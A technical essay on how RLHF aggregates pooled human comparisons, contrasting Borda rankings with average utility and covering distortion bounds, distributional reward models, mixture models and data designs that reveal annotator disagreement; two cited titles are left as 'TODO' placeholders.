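For one person, the probability that $a$ beats a random draw from the pool is the share of the pool that the person likes less, counting ties as half. This is the alternative's percentile in that person's ranking. If $F_z$ is the function that turns a person's utilities into percentiles, averaging over people gives

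$$\text{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big], \qquad \bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[u(a,z)\big]$$

With three equally common alternatives, the percentiles for first, second and third place are 83, 50 and 17. In the a-b-c example, 30% of people rank b first and 70% rank it second, so its average percentile is 60. The average for a is 57, because 60% rank it first and 40% rank it last.

Percentiles compress strong preferences because they cannot go above 100 or below 0. Once a response is someone's favourite, making it ten times as valuable to them does not change its percentile. If a person's utilities for the responses in the pool follow a normal distribution, improving a response from average to one standard deviation above average raises its percentile by 34 points. A further improvement of the same size adds 14 points, and the next one adds 2.

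The same compression applies to harm. When a developer pools comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, a dangerous response can do no worse than come last on harmlessness, and a mildly rude response would get the same percentile if it were the worst in its pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this kind of averaging explains why their reward model trained on both criteria sometimes preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt, because such answers score well on helpfulness, which can outweigh the harm.

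Percentiles also give everyone equal influence. Each person's percentiles average 50 across the pool, whether the person cares deeply about the answers or hardly at all. If everyone's utilities have the same spread and fall in equal steps, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility. For instance, the two rankings match if every café customer values their favourite drink at 2, the next at 1 and the last at 0, however much the customers disagree about which drinks are better.

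### Advice that helps a few people a lot

Siththaranjan and colleagues did not assign utilities in their college-admissions example, but suppose that information about Pell Grants is worth +10 to the 20% of users who want it and −1 to the other 80%, compared with 0 for the alternative content. Its average utility is then

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 1.2$$

The information is better on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit scores it 1.39 points below the other content.

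That score would be the same whether the information were worth +1 or +1,000 to low-income students. At +1 the fit would be right, because the average would be −0.6. The two rankings disagree whenever the benefit is above +4, and the comparisons don't show whether it is.

The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when the majority in every pair prefers the alternative with the higher average, so the problem is not simply a majority outvoting a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this in the a-b-c example with the following utilities.

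| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, which matches the order of average utility. The Borda ranking puts b first, even though a's average utility is more than twice b's.

Other utilities would produce the same rankings, and so the same comparisons, but support Borda's choice. If people value their first choice at 3 and their last at 0, and everyone who ranks b second values it at 2.9, then b averages 2.93 and a averages 1.8.

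### Why comparisons cannot identify average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data. Their proof needs only two alternatives. Let a be worth 0 to everyone, and consider two possible populations:

- In one, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1.
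- In the other, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1.

In both populations, half of all comparisons favour b. A method that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore rank a and b the same way for both. If it ranks b above a, it is wrong about the second population; otherwise, it is wrong about the first.

Random errors do not remove the problem. Suppose users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, and again 20% of them value the grant information at +10 and the rest at −1. It will win 41.5% of comparisons, the same share as if every user considered it 0.34 points worse than the other content. Its average utility is +1.2 in the first case and −0.34 in the second.

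Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility. If it did, each extra point of utility would add the same amount to the win rate, whoever received it, and a developer could calculate the average difference from the pooled win rate. The logistic curve flattens out, so raising the grant information's value to a low-income student from 10 to 20 hardly changes how often that student chooses it. A developer who wants to rank by average utility therefore needs another kind of data, or assumptions about how strongly people feel.

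### How much average utility a method can lose

A method that cannot find the best response might still find a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss with a quantity from voting theory called *distortion*:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of what the method chooses}}$$

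A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best response. A distortion of 5 means it achieves, in the worst case, a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

They assumed that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same precision parameter, written here as $\eta$. Because the scale is fixed, $\eta$ has a concrete meaning: it determines how reliably a user picks the better response when the difference is as large as it can be. With unlimited data, the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee is

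$$R = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. For the Borda winner, they prove an upper bound of $R^2$, or about $\eta^2/4$.

| $\eta$ | Chance of picking the better response at the largest difference | Best possible guarantee, $R$ | Upper bound for Borda, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
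| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

They also prove that Borda's distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large. Its worst case therefore grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically in $\eta$, and is always worse than the best possible guarantee if there are at least three alternatives.

The guarantee gets worse as users become more reliable because their errors carry information about how strongly they feel. Dividing the differences in the grant example by ten puts it on the new scale. The information is then worth 1 to the 20% who need it and 0 to the high-income users, while the alternative content is worth 0 to the first group and 0.1 to the second. The average utilities are 0.2 for the information and 0.08 for the alternative. With $\eta = 1$, high-income users are close to indifferent and choose almost at random, so the information wins 53% of comparisons and comes first.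 With $\eta = 10$, it wins 41.5% and comes second, so the developer gets an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.2.

The lower limit on distortion comes from a population in which every pair of responses splits evenly. Let $\eta = 10$, and suppose 4.8% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Then every pair ties, yet a's average utility is 0.048, about five times that of the others. If there are many responses, a method can do little better than pick one at random, and it will usually miss a. This argument assumes one comparison per user. With more, a method could use patterns in each user's choices, but the limit still applies to any method, such as Borda, that is unlikely to choose a response that loses to every other.

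*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game between two players, each of whom decides how often to give each response, and doesn't use a reward model. A player does well if people prefer that player's responses to the opponent's. The method looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time, which voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*. In the a-b-c example, a beats both other responses, so the method always gives a. If three responses beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, it gives each of them a third of the time.

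The proof of the guarantee is short. Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines, which gives the following bound for any two responses:

$$p(x,y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\big), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \frac12}{\eta}$$

Let $x$ be the Nash choice and $y$ the response with the highest average utility. Nothing beats the Nash choice more than half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero and $\bar u(y)/\bar u(x)$ is at most $L/\ell = R$. The same steps work for a mix. The Borda winner may lose a direct comparison with $y$, so the proof for Borda has to compare each of them with the pool and use the straight-line bounds twice, which produces the square.

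Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it does not do better in every case. With only two responses it follows the majority, as Borda does, so it also rejects the grant information when $\eta = 10$. In the a-b-c example it chooses a, which is right for the utilities in the table but wrong for the version in which b averages 2.93. The fraction of utility lost also depends on where zero utility is set. If both kinds of content gave every user an additional fixed benefit, choosing the wrong one would lose a smaller fraction of the total.

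### When training must stay close to the original model

The bounds for Borda assume that the developer can train the language model to always give the highest-scoring response. In practice, training penalises large changes to the model, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of the standard pipeline can then grow exponentially with $\eta$.

Suppose $\eta = 10$ and 99.9% of people value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The remaining 0.1% value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Both a and b rarely beat c, but b does so more often (in 0.10% of comparisons, against 0.06% for a) because its few supporters almost always choose it. If c makes up 99.9% of the comparison pool, these rare wins give b a higher Borda score than a, although a wins 73% of direct comparisons with b.

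This does no harm if the model can learn to give c. But suppose the original model almost never gives c, and the developer allows only small changes. Training can then shift the model only between a and b, and it shifts towards b, even though the average utility of a is about 100 times that of b. Nash learning would compare a and b directly and choose a. Its guarantee of $R$ still holds when the trained model has to stay close to the original.

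This example works only if the pool is very different from the responses the model actually gives. When the pool comes from the original model itself, Gölz and colleagues can prove only that the distortion is at least about $\eta$, and they do not know whether the loss can be as large as in this example. They also show that, for any given $\eta$, the distortion can be unlimited if the developer chooses pairs rather than drawing the two responses independently.

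They point out that Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has the same weaknesses, because it also fits a Bradley–Terry model to pooled votes. Another chatbot could be about $\eta$ times as useful to the average visitor as the top-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so the two chatbots in a comparison are not independent draws. All these results describe worst-case populations and do not show how much utility real systems lose.

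### Intensity from rankings

The strongest defence of Borda's rule is that rankings contain some information about how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) starts from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for ranking three or more alternatives can meet four reasonable-looking conditions. One of them, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks x against y. Borda's rule violates this condition, because the order of a and b in our example depends on how people rank c.

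Maskin argues that the condition is too strict. If someone ranks z between x and y, the difference in utility between x and y is probably larger than if z comes above or below both. For example, if a person's utilities for three drinks are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between neighbouring drinks in the ranking is 0.25, while the gap between the first and last is 0.5. He proposes a weaker condition, which also lets the overall ranking of x and y depend on how many alternatives each person places between them. He proves that Borda's is the only rule that meets this condition along with several mild ones, such as treating all voters and all alternatives alike. His proof assumes a continuous population of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of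 voters.

Inferring intensity from rankings assumes that we know nothing in advance that distinguishes the alternatives. This is reasonable when designing a voting rule before knowing the candidates, but less so for a pool of chatbot responses. If a model produces five wordings of the same answer and an annotator ranks all five between x and y, the number of wordings reflects how the model tends to generate text and is weak evidence of how much the annotator prefers x to y. In the grant example, a developer can also guess that including the information matters more to low-income students than omitting it does to anyone else.

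Borda's rule weighs one person's preferences against another's, although Maskin's conditions don't directly specify how to do this. Maskin notes that one person who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two people who each rank y one place above x. Whether that is fair depends on how much those places matter to each person.

### Acceptable answers and bland ones

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable options. In the a-b-c example, 40% of people rank a last and nobody ranks b last. It seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer to avoid responses that many users dislike. Halpern and colleagues also report the standard criticism, from Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, that such a rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

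Comparisons alone cannot show whether the answer with the highest Borda score is a good compromise or merely dull. Suppose annotators compare a witty answer, an earnest one, a plain one and a clumsy one. From best to worst, half of them rank the answers witty, plain, clumsy, earnest, and the other half rank them earnest, plain, clumsy, witty. The plain answer has the highest Borda score, with 0.625 against 0.5 for the witty and earnest ones. If people value their favourite at 10, the plain answer at 3, the clumsy one at 2 and their least favourite at 0, the witty answer averages 5 and the plain answer is a poor choice. But if they find their least favourite offensive and value it at −10, the rankings stay the same, while the witty answer averages 0 and the plain one is better.

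Average utility also has difficulties, because it requires a common scale on which ten points for one person count the same as ten points for another. Maskin points out that we can check whether someone prefers tea to coffee by offering both, but have no similar test of how strongly they prefer it. Offering lotteries reveals how people feel about risk rather than how strong their preferences are. If we avoid the problem by stretching everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, average utility reduces to a majority vote when there are two alternatives, and the low-income students lose again.

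A few people with extreme preferences can also have a large effect on average utility. If 1% of users value an insulting style at +100 and the other 99% at −1, its average utility is +0.01, slightly above that of a neutral style worth 0 to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous, so compressing strong preferences may sometimes be desirable.

Average utility also doesn't depend on how evenly the benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response scores higher if people's utilities are multiplied together. They report that one comparison per person cannot identify the better response by that standard either.

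The choice between the Borda ranking and average utility matters most when some people have much more at stake than others. Few people gain or lose much over tone or length, so the Borda ranking, which gives everyone equal weight, is reasonable there. For financial aid or medical advice, average utility is a better target, because a small inconvenience to most users should not outweigh a large benefit to a few. A developer could reasonably want average utility with a limit on how much any one person's preferences count, but setting that limit is a value judgment.

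### When annotators gain by misreporting

Under Borda's rule, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their preferences. In the a-b-c example, 60% of people want a but the fit puts b first. Suppose some of that 60% vote for c whenever they see b against c, although they prefer b. Each such vote lowers b's win rate and leaves a's unchanged. Once more than 10% of all annotators do this, a comes first. They can vote against a's main rival every time it appears without knowing how anyone else will vote or seeing a full list of the alternatives.

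With two alternatives, nobody can gain by misreporting their preference, since voting for the one they like less only helps it. Average utility can be manipulated even with two alternatives. If users report numbers, high-income users who would lose one point from reading about Pell Grants can claim to lose three. The reported average is then $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 3 = -0.4$, and the Pell Grant information ranks second. Low-income students could respond by claiming +20, which would reverse the result again. Maskin regards this as a reason to prefer rankings to reported intensities.

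Contractors who will never use the chatbot have little reason to do any of this. The incentive is greater when the comparisons come from a product's users or from an organised group that wants the model to favour its views.

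## Modelling disagreement and collecting data that reveal it

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each alternative a single score, which doesn't show how much people disagreed. To preserve that information, some researchers build models that represent disagreement, and others ask annotators for more than one forced choice.

### A distribution of utility for each alternative

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each alternative instead of one number. The distribution estimates how utility varies with hidden context. It does not represent uncertainty from limited data, so it need not narrow to a single point even with unlimited data.

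One version assumes a normal distribution and outputs its mean $m(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$, or spread. If $a$ beats $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(a)-m(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If $a$'s mean is one point higher and both spreads are 1, the model predicts that $a$ will win 76% of the time. If $a$'s spread is 3 instead, the prediction falls to 62%. Training therefore widens the distribution of a response whose results are less predictable than the means alone would suggest.

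The other version is categorical. It uses ten evenly spaced utility levels between 0 and 1 and outputs the probability $q_i(a)$ of each level $i$. Its loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i(a)\,q_j(b)\,O_{ij}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is 1 if level $i$ is higher than level $j$, ½ if they are the same, and 0 otherwise. This version can represent a response that half of people love and the other half hate, which a normal curve cannot do well.

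Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the amount of hidden context in a data set with

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[m(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much average utility varies between alternatives, and the extra term in the denominator is the average variation within each one. An $r^2$ of 1 means no hidden context, and lower values mean more hidden context. In the earlier simulation of the numbers from 0 to 1, where people disagreed only about those from 0.8 upwards, the true $r^2$ was 0.34. The method correctly fitted wide distributions to the numbers people disagreed about.

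### A test with conflicting criteria

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the HH-RLHF comparisons, some of which annotators judged by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models based on Meta's Llama-2-7B language model.

Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so at first a reward model could learn to judge responses to those prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

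| Training data | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions correctly showed more hidden context in the combined data, but their estimates of the amount differ. In the helpfulness data, hidden context accounts for 11% of the variation in utility under the normal version and 37% under the categorical version. A developer can therefore use $r^2$ from one version to compare data sets, but shouldn't treat it as an absolute measure of hidden context.

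The researchers also used the distributions to choose responses cautiously, scoring each one by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher cautious score, at −0.2 compared with −1.5.

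They tested this on the same jailbreak prompts and ordinary questions as the standard models. For the jailbreaks, they had 187 pairs of answers, with one safe and one harmful in each pair.

| Model trained on both criteria | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
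| Categorical version, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring, since without it both versions did worse than the standard model. With cautious scoring, the categorical model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The normal model with cautious scoring did so in 38, a smaller improvement that chance could explain.

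The standard model trained on harmlessness alone did better still, at about 4%. So if the developer has a record of which criterion each annotator used, it may be better to train two reward models and combine them explicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues intended their method for cases without such a record. The test shows that the method can detect a strong conflict between criteria, but they had created much of it by relabelling the data. They also did not train a chatbot with these reward models to see whether it would resist jailbreaks.

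### What a fitted spread can mean

The model estimates the spread from the same pooled comparisons that cannot identify average utility, so whatever the data leave undetermined must come from the model's assumptions. In the normal version, doubling every mean and every spread changes none of the predictions. With only two alternatives, the data provide a single win rate. If $a$ wins 60% of the time, the gap between the means must be about a quarter of the combined spread, $\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}$, but the data don't determine the size of either.

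More alternatives provide more information, but the model may not be able to fit it. In the a-b-c example, where a beats b and c 60% of the time each and b beats c 90% of the time, no normal distributions reproduce all three win rates. The gap between two means must be 0.25 times that pair's combined spread for a 60% win rate, and 1.28 times for a 90% win rate. The gap between a and c must also equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, and no choice of the three spreads satisfies all these conditions.

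The categorical version can fit the same win rates perfectly, but in more than one way. Here are two solutions that use its ten levels, written as ninths:

| | a | b | c | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 9/9 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 3/9 (90%) or 1/9 (10%) | 2/9 | a, with 0.60 against 0.31 for b |
| Second fit | 9/9 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 8/9 (90%) or 6/9 (10%) | 7/9 | b, with 0.87 against 0.60 for a |

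The loss depends only on which level is higher, so it is the same for both fits. A developer who read the means as average utilities would choose a after the first fit and b after the second.

The spread also doesn't show why people's choices varied. A response could have a wide distribution because half of annotators firmly dislike it or because everyone finds it hard to judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models with a fitted scale for each comparison, similarly does not assume that the scale measures annotators' noise. Its analysis indicates that differences in response length can change the scale even when the strength of preference stays the same.

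Both versions also treat the utilities of the two responses as independent draws. But a person who likes one sarcastic response may like the other too. The two reactions then partly cancel in a comparison, so the model can underestimate how much people disagree about sarcasm.

Cautious scoring is sensible when a wide distribution signals danger, but it can penalise something a minority needs. In the college-admissions example, information about Pell Grants has a utility of +10 for low-income students, who make up 20% of users, and −1 for everyone else. Its 1st percentile is −1, below the alternative content's 0, so a cautious model would reject it even if the benefit to low-income students were a hundred times larger.

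### Fitting several types of annotator

A *mixture model* assumes that there are a few types of annotator, each with its own reward function. If type $k$ makes up a share $\lambda_k$ of the population and has reward $r_k$, the probability of all the choices one person makes is

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \prod_{i} \sigma\big(r_k(y_i) - r_k(z_i)\big)$$

where the person preferred $y_i$ to $z_i$ in comparison $i$. Developers often fit such models by *expectation–maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. The program first estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, then refits each type's reward function, giving more weight to the people who probably belong to it.

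Suppose half of a café's customers value tea two points above coffee and the other half value coffee two points above tea. A customer who orders tea once has an 88% probability of belonging to the first group. After three orders of tea and none of coffee, this rises to 99.8%. But if each customer orders only once, half the orders are for tea and half for coffee, and a single group of customers who are indifferent between the drinks would explain the orders equally well.

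*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes recent methods that use this procedure to find types of annotator and train a separate language model for each. This avoids averaging the types, but the developer has to choose the number of types, and people assigned to the same type may still disagree. MixDPO, a 2026 method by Imai and colleagues, instead fits a continuous distribution of how sensitive people are to differences in reward. This describes differences in how strong or consistent people's preferences are more naturally than differences in what they like.

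### Fitting a score for each person

If the records identify who made each choice, a developer can estimate a separate set of scores for each person. But each person compares too few responses to estimate all their scores. With 1,000 users and 1,000 responses, the developer would have to estimate a million scores.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) reduces the amount of data needed by assuming that a few features of each item account for people's scores. If five features were enough and each score were a weighted sum of them, the developer would need five numbers per user and five per response. For 1,000 users and 1,000 responses, that is 10,000 numbers instead of a million. The method allows more flexible relationships than a weighted sum, as long as they are smooth. When two users agree about some items, one user's scores for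 the remaining items then help to predict the other's.

They prove a bound on the error of every individual score, whereas earlier work on such models had bounded only the overall error. They also show how to calculate the uncertainty in one person's ranking. Their method needs far fewer comparisons per person than ranking each person's items separately. They tested it on simulated data and on viewing records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform.

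The guarantees assume that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula and compares randomly selected pairs from a shared list of items. Chatbot users rarely see the same responses, whereas video viewers often see the same videos, so a chatbot developer would need to extend the method to new responses, for example by calculating their features from the text. Fan and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to reward models for language models, but the Kuaishou test doesn't show how well this would work.

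Other methods summarise each user in a short list of numbers that a shared reward model takes as input. Halpern and colleagues report that some of these methods estimate the list from a handful of the user's choices, either as a position in a space of tastes or as weights on a few common reward functions. This gives the reward model part of the hidden context. It also reduces the incentive to misreport preferences, because a user's choices mainly affect the answers that user receives. But a new user has made no choices yet, so the model has to start with a guess or ask the user.

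### Reward ensembles that match the votes

A developer with no record of who made each comparison can still try to represent the range of opinion. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern et al., 2025) proposes fitting a small set, or *ensemble*, of reward functions. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of its reward functions that favour one response equals the share of annotators who do.

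For the a-b-c example, ten reward functions are enough to reproduce all three win rates exactly, which the Bradley–Terry fit does not do. Six rank the responses a-b-c, three rank them b-c-a, and one ranks them c-b-a.

The number of reward functions needed doesn't have to grow with the number of annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* proves that an ensemble with an average error of $\varepsilon$ needs a number of functions at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the permitted error doubles this bound. It also proves that leaving out extreme outliers keeps the ensemble nearly calibrated. But the error from leaving out a view depends on how common the view is. Without the one function that ranks c-b-a, the ensemble in our example would predict that b always beats c, when b actually wins 90% of the time.

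A calibrated ensemble may also contain combinations of opinions that nobody holds. Another ten functions fit the same win rates: five rank a-b-c, three b-c-a, one b-a-c and one c-a-b. The original ensemble implies that response a is the favourite of 60% of people, but this one implies only 50%. If a chatbot picked a function at random for each conversation and gave that function's top-ranked response, how often it gave response a would depend on which of these two equally accurate ensembles it used.

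Calibration also doesn't distinguish lasting opinions from random answers. If every annotator chose by tossing a coin, a calibrated ensemble would split evenly between the two responses, just as it would if half the annotators consistently preferred one and half the other.

### Indifference and an even split

No training method can recover information that anonymous comparisons leave out. Shirali and colleagues point out that this includes methods that train a language model directly, without a reward model. The developer therefore has to collect more than anonymous comparisons.

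Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what different kinds of data reveal about disagreement over one pair of responses. They count a choice of the first response as +1, a choice of the second as −1 and no preference as 0. Let $m$ be a person's average answer if they could judge the pair many times with a fresh mind. Three quantities then describe the population:

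- The overall preference, $\bar m$, is the average of $m$ across people.
- The lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ across people.
- The share of answers that express no preference is $\alpha$.

If people have to choose, and those with no preference toss a fair coin, the first response wins with probability $(1+\bar m)/2$. One forced choice per person therefore reveals $\bar m$ and nothing else. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any $\alpha$ and $\tau$ fit the same data if neither is negative and

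$$\alpha \le 1-|\bar m|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\bar m^2$$

If 70% of people choose the first response, for instance, the share with no preference could be between 0 and 60%. If everyone has a preference, $\tau$ could be between 0 and 0.84.

An even split is the hardest case. The next table shows three populations that look identical when each person makes one forced choice.

| Population | First response wins | Same person gives the same answer twice | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
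|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it varies at random from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

To tell all three populations apart, a developer needs to ask the same person twice and allow "no preference" as an answer. Asking twice distinguishes the firmly divided population from the other two, while the "no preference" option identifies the indifferent one.

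Saravanan and colleagues also derive a simple formula for lasting disagreement. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different people disagree about a pair and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

For example, if different people disagree 40% of the time and the same person changes their answer 30% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.2, on a scale where 1 means a 50–50 split between people who never change their answers. Most of the disagreement in this example would be temporary.

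Estimating $\tau$ for one pair of responses takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure of placing both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ on the correct side of a threshold when each is at least 0.1 away from it, their guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated comparisons, 61,000 single ones and 1,000 with a "no preference" option. This bound is cautious, but even a rough estimate needs many repeats. Their simulations used a threshold of 0.15 and up to 64 repeats per pair. With 64 repeats and an even split, the standard error of $\tau$ is about 0.12, so the estimate for a pair with a true $\tau$ of 0.02 would be above the threshold about one time in seven.

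Estimating the average $\tau$ across a data set takes far fewer judgments per pair, because the formula also holds for averages. A developer could take 1,000 pairs and have one person judge each pair twice and another person judge it once. This would give the average with a standard error of about 0.04, though it would not show which pairs caused the lasting disagreement.

The formula assumes that the two answers from the same person are independent, given that person's opinion. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes $\tau$ look larger. Habits have the same effect. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will give the same answer twice if the order stays the same, so the developer should reverse the order the second time. A lasting difference between annotators might also come from a repeated mistake, as when one annotator never notices a false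 claim that others always catch.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on data simulated from their own model, so these problems could not arise. They also assume that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either answer, which favours forced choices. If these people instead tend to choose the longer answer, forced choices misstate even the overall preference.

### Allowing people to express no preference

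A "no preference" button is easy to add, but developers have to keep the answers it collects separate from firm votes. Christiano and colleagues used a loss that counts a tie as half a win for each clip, so ten people with no preference have the same effect as five firm votes for each clip. Fitting a model that predicts ties would preserve the difference. *TODO* (2024) presents a method of this kind that trains language models on tied pairs as well as clear preferences.

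The button reveals $\alpha$ only if people use it honestly and it doesn't change how they judge. Annotators in a hurry may press it to avoid reading, and others may avoid it because they think they are supposed to have an opinion. The button also combines several situations. "These answers are equally good" means either one will do, while "I can't tell which is correct" is a reason to ask an expert. Separate buttons would help, as long as annotators understood the difference.

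### Two different comparisons from each person

A developer can keep people from relying on memory of their first answer by asking each person about two different pairs. This works if the same tastes affect both choices. Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and one of those features is length. In one population, nobody cares about length. In another, half the people value the longer response in each pair at two points more than the shorter one, and the other half value it at two points less.

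In both populations, the longer response is chosen 50% of the time. But if each person judges two pairs that differ only in length, their two answers will match (both longer or both shorter) 50% of the time in the first population and 79% in the second. The developer only needs to know that both answers came from the same person, not who that person is.

More generally, if the reward is linear and every taste in the population has an equally common opposite, people split evenly on every pair, whether their tastes are mild or extreme. Reversing one person's tastes reverses both of their choices but doesn't change how often the two choices match, so a second comparison from each person can reveal how strong tastes are when single choices can't.

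Halpern and colleagues credit the general result to two 2026 papers, both of which assume that the reward is linear in known features. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, while Luise Ge and colleagues assume that people make no errors. One comparison per person is not enough to determine which response would be better by a standard that favours equality between people, but under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of types.

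These assumptions matter most when the developer wants to know how strongly people feel. If people make no errors, someone who cares a little about length makes the same choices as someone who cares a lot. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people who care more choose more consistently, so the learner can infer the strength of a preference from consistency. But the learner will then mistake an annotator who cares deeply and reads carelessly for one who is nearly indifferent.

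If each user made two similar choices, a few hundred users would be enough to tell apart the two populations that each chose the grant information in 41.5% of comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, 26% of the divided population would choose the information both times, compared with 17% of the population in which everyone values it at −0.34.

It is much harder to tell whether the benefit to low-income students is more than +4, above which the information is better on average. If the benefit is +10, 25.8% of users choose the information both times, compared with 25.1% if it is +4. Distinguishing those rates takes about 15,000 users, even if the developer already knows the size of each group and what the high-income users want. Unlimited data would identify the benefit, but a realistic data set might not, because people with strong preferences hardly ever choose against them.

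### Choosing the best of three

Researchers could also show annotators three responses and ask for the best one. Both ensembles fitted the a-b-c win rates, but a is the favourite of 60% of people in the original and 50% in the alternative. How often annotators choose a from all three would show which ensemble is right.

If there are three responses and people make no errors, these choices and the pairwise win rates together determine the share of people with each ranking. For instance, everyone who prefers a to b either ranks a first or has the ranking c-a-b. The share with the ranking c-a-b is therefore a's win rate against b minus the share who choose a from all three. In the original population, this is 60% minus 60%, or zero. Similar subtractions give the other shares.

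With more responses or random errors, the calculation needs further assumptions. According to Halpern and colleagues, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under suitable structural conditions, best-of-three choices provide essentially complete identification in a model of hidden utilities. The third option must also not change how people feel about the other two. This assumption would fail if, for example, a very poor response made an average one look good.

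A full ranking of three responses contains even more information. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. This is compatible with the result about two comparisons per person, because the proof concerns data in which each person compares only one pair, so nothing links one choice to another. Two comparisons by the same person are linked, as are the comparisons within a ranking.

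Raheja and Pochhi credit the proof to Qin and colleagues, but it appears to be by Chidambaram and colleagues, whose paper has "the necessity of ternary preferences" in its title. "Ternary" there appears to mean rankings of three responses, while in *TODO* it means that people can prefer either response or call a tie. The result is therefore not evidence that a "no preference" button would identify types of annotator.

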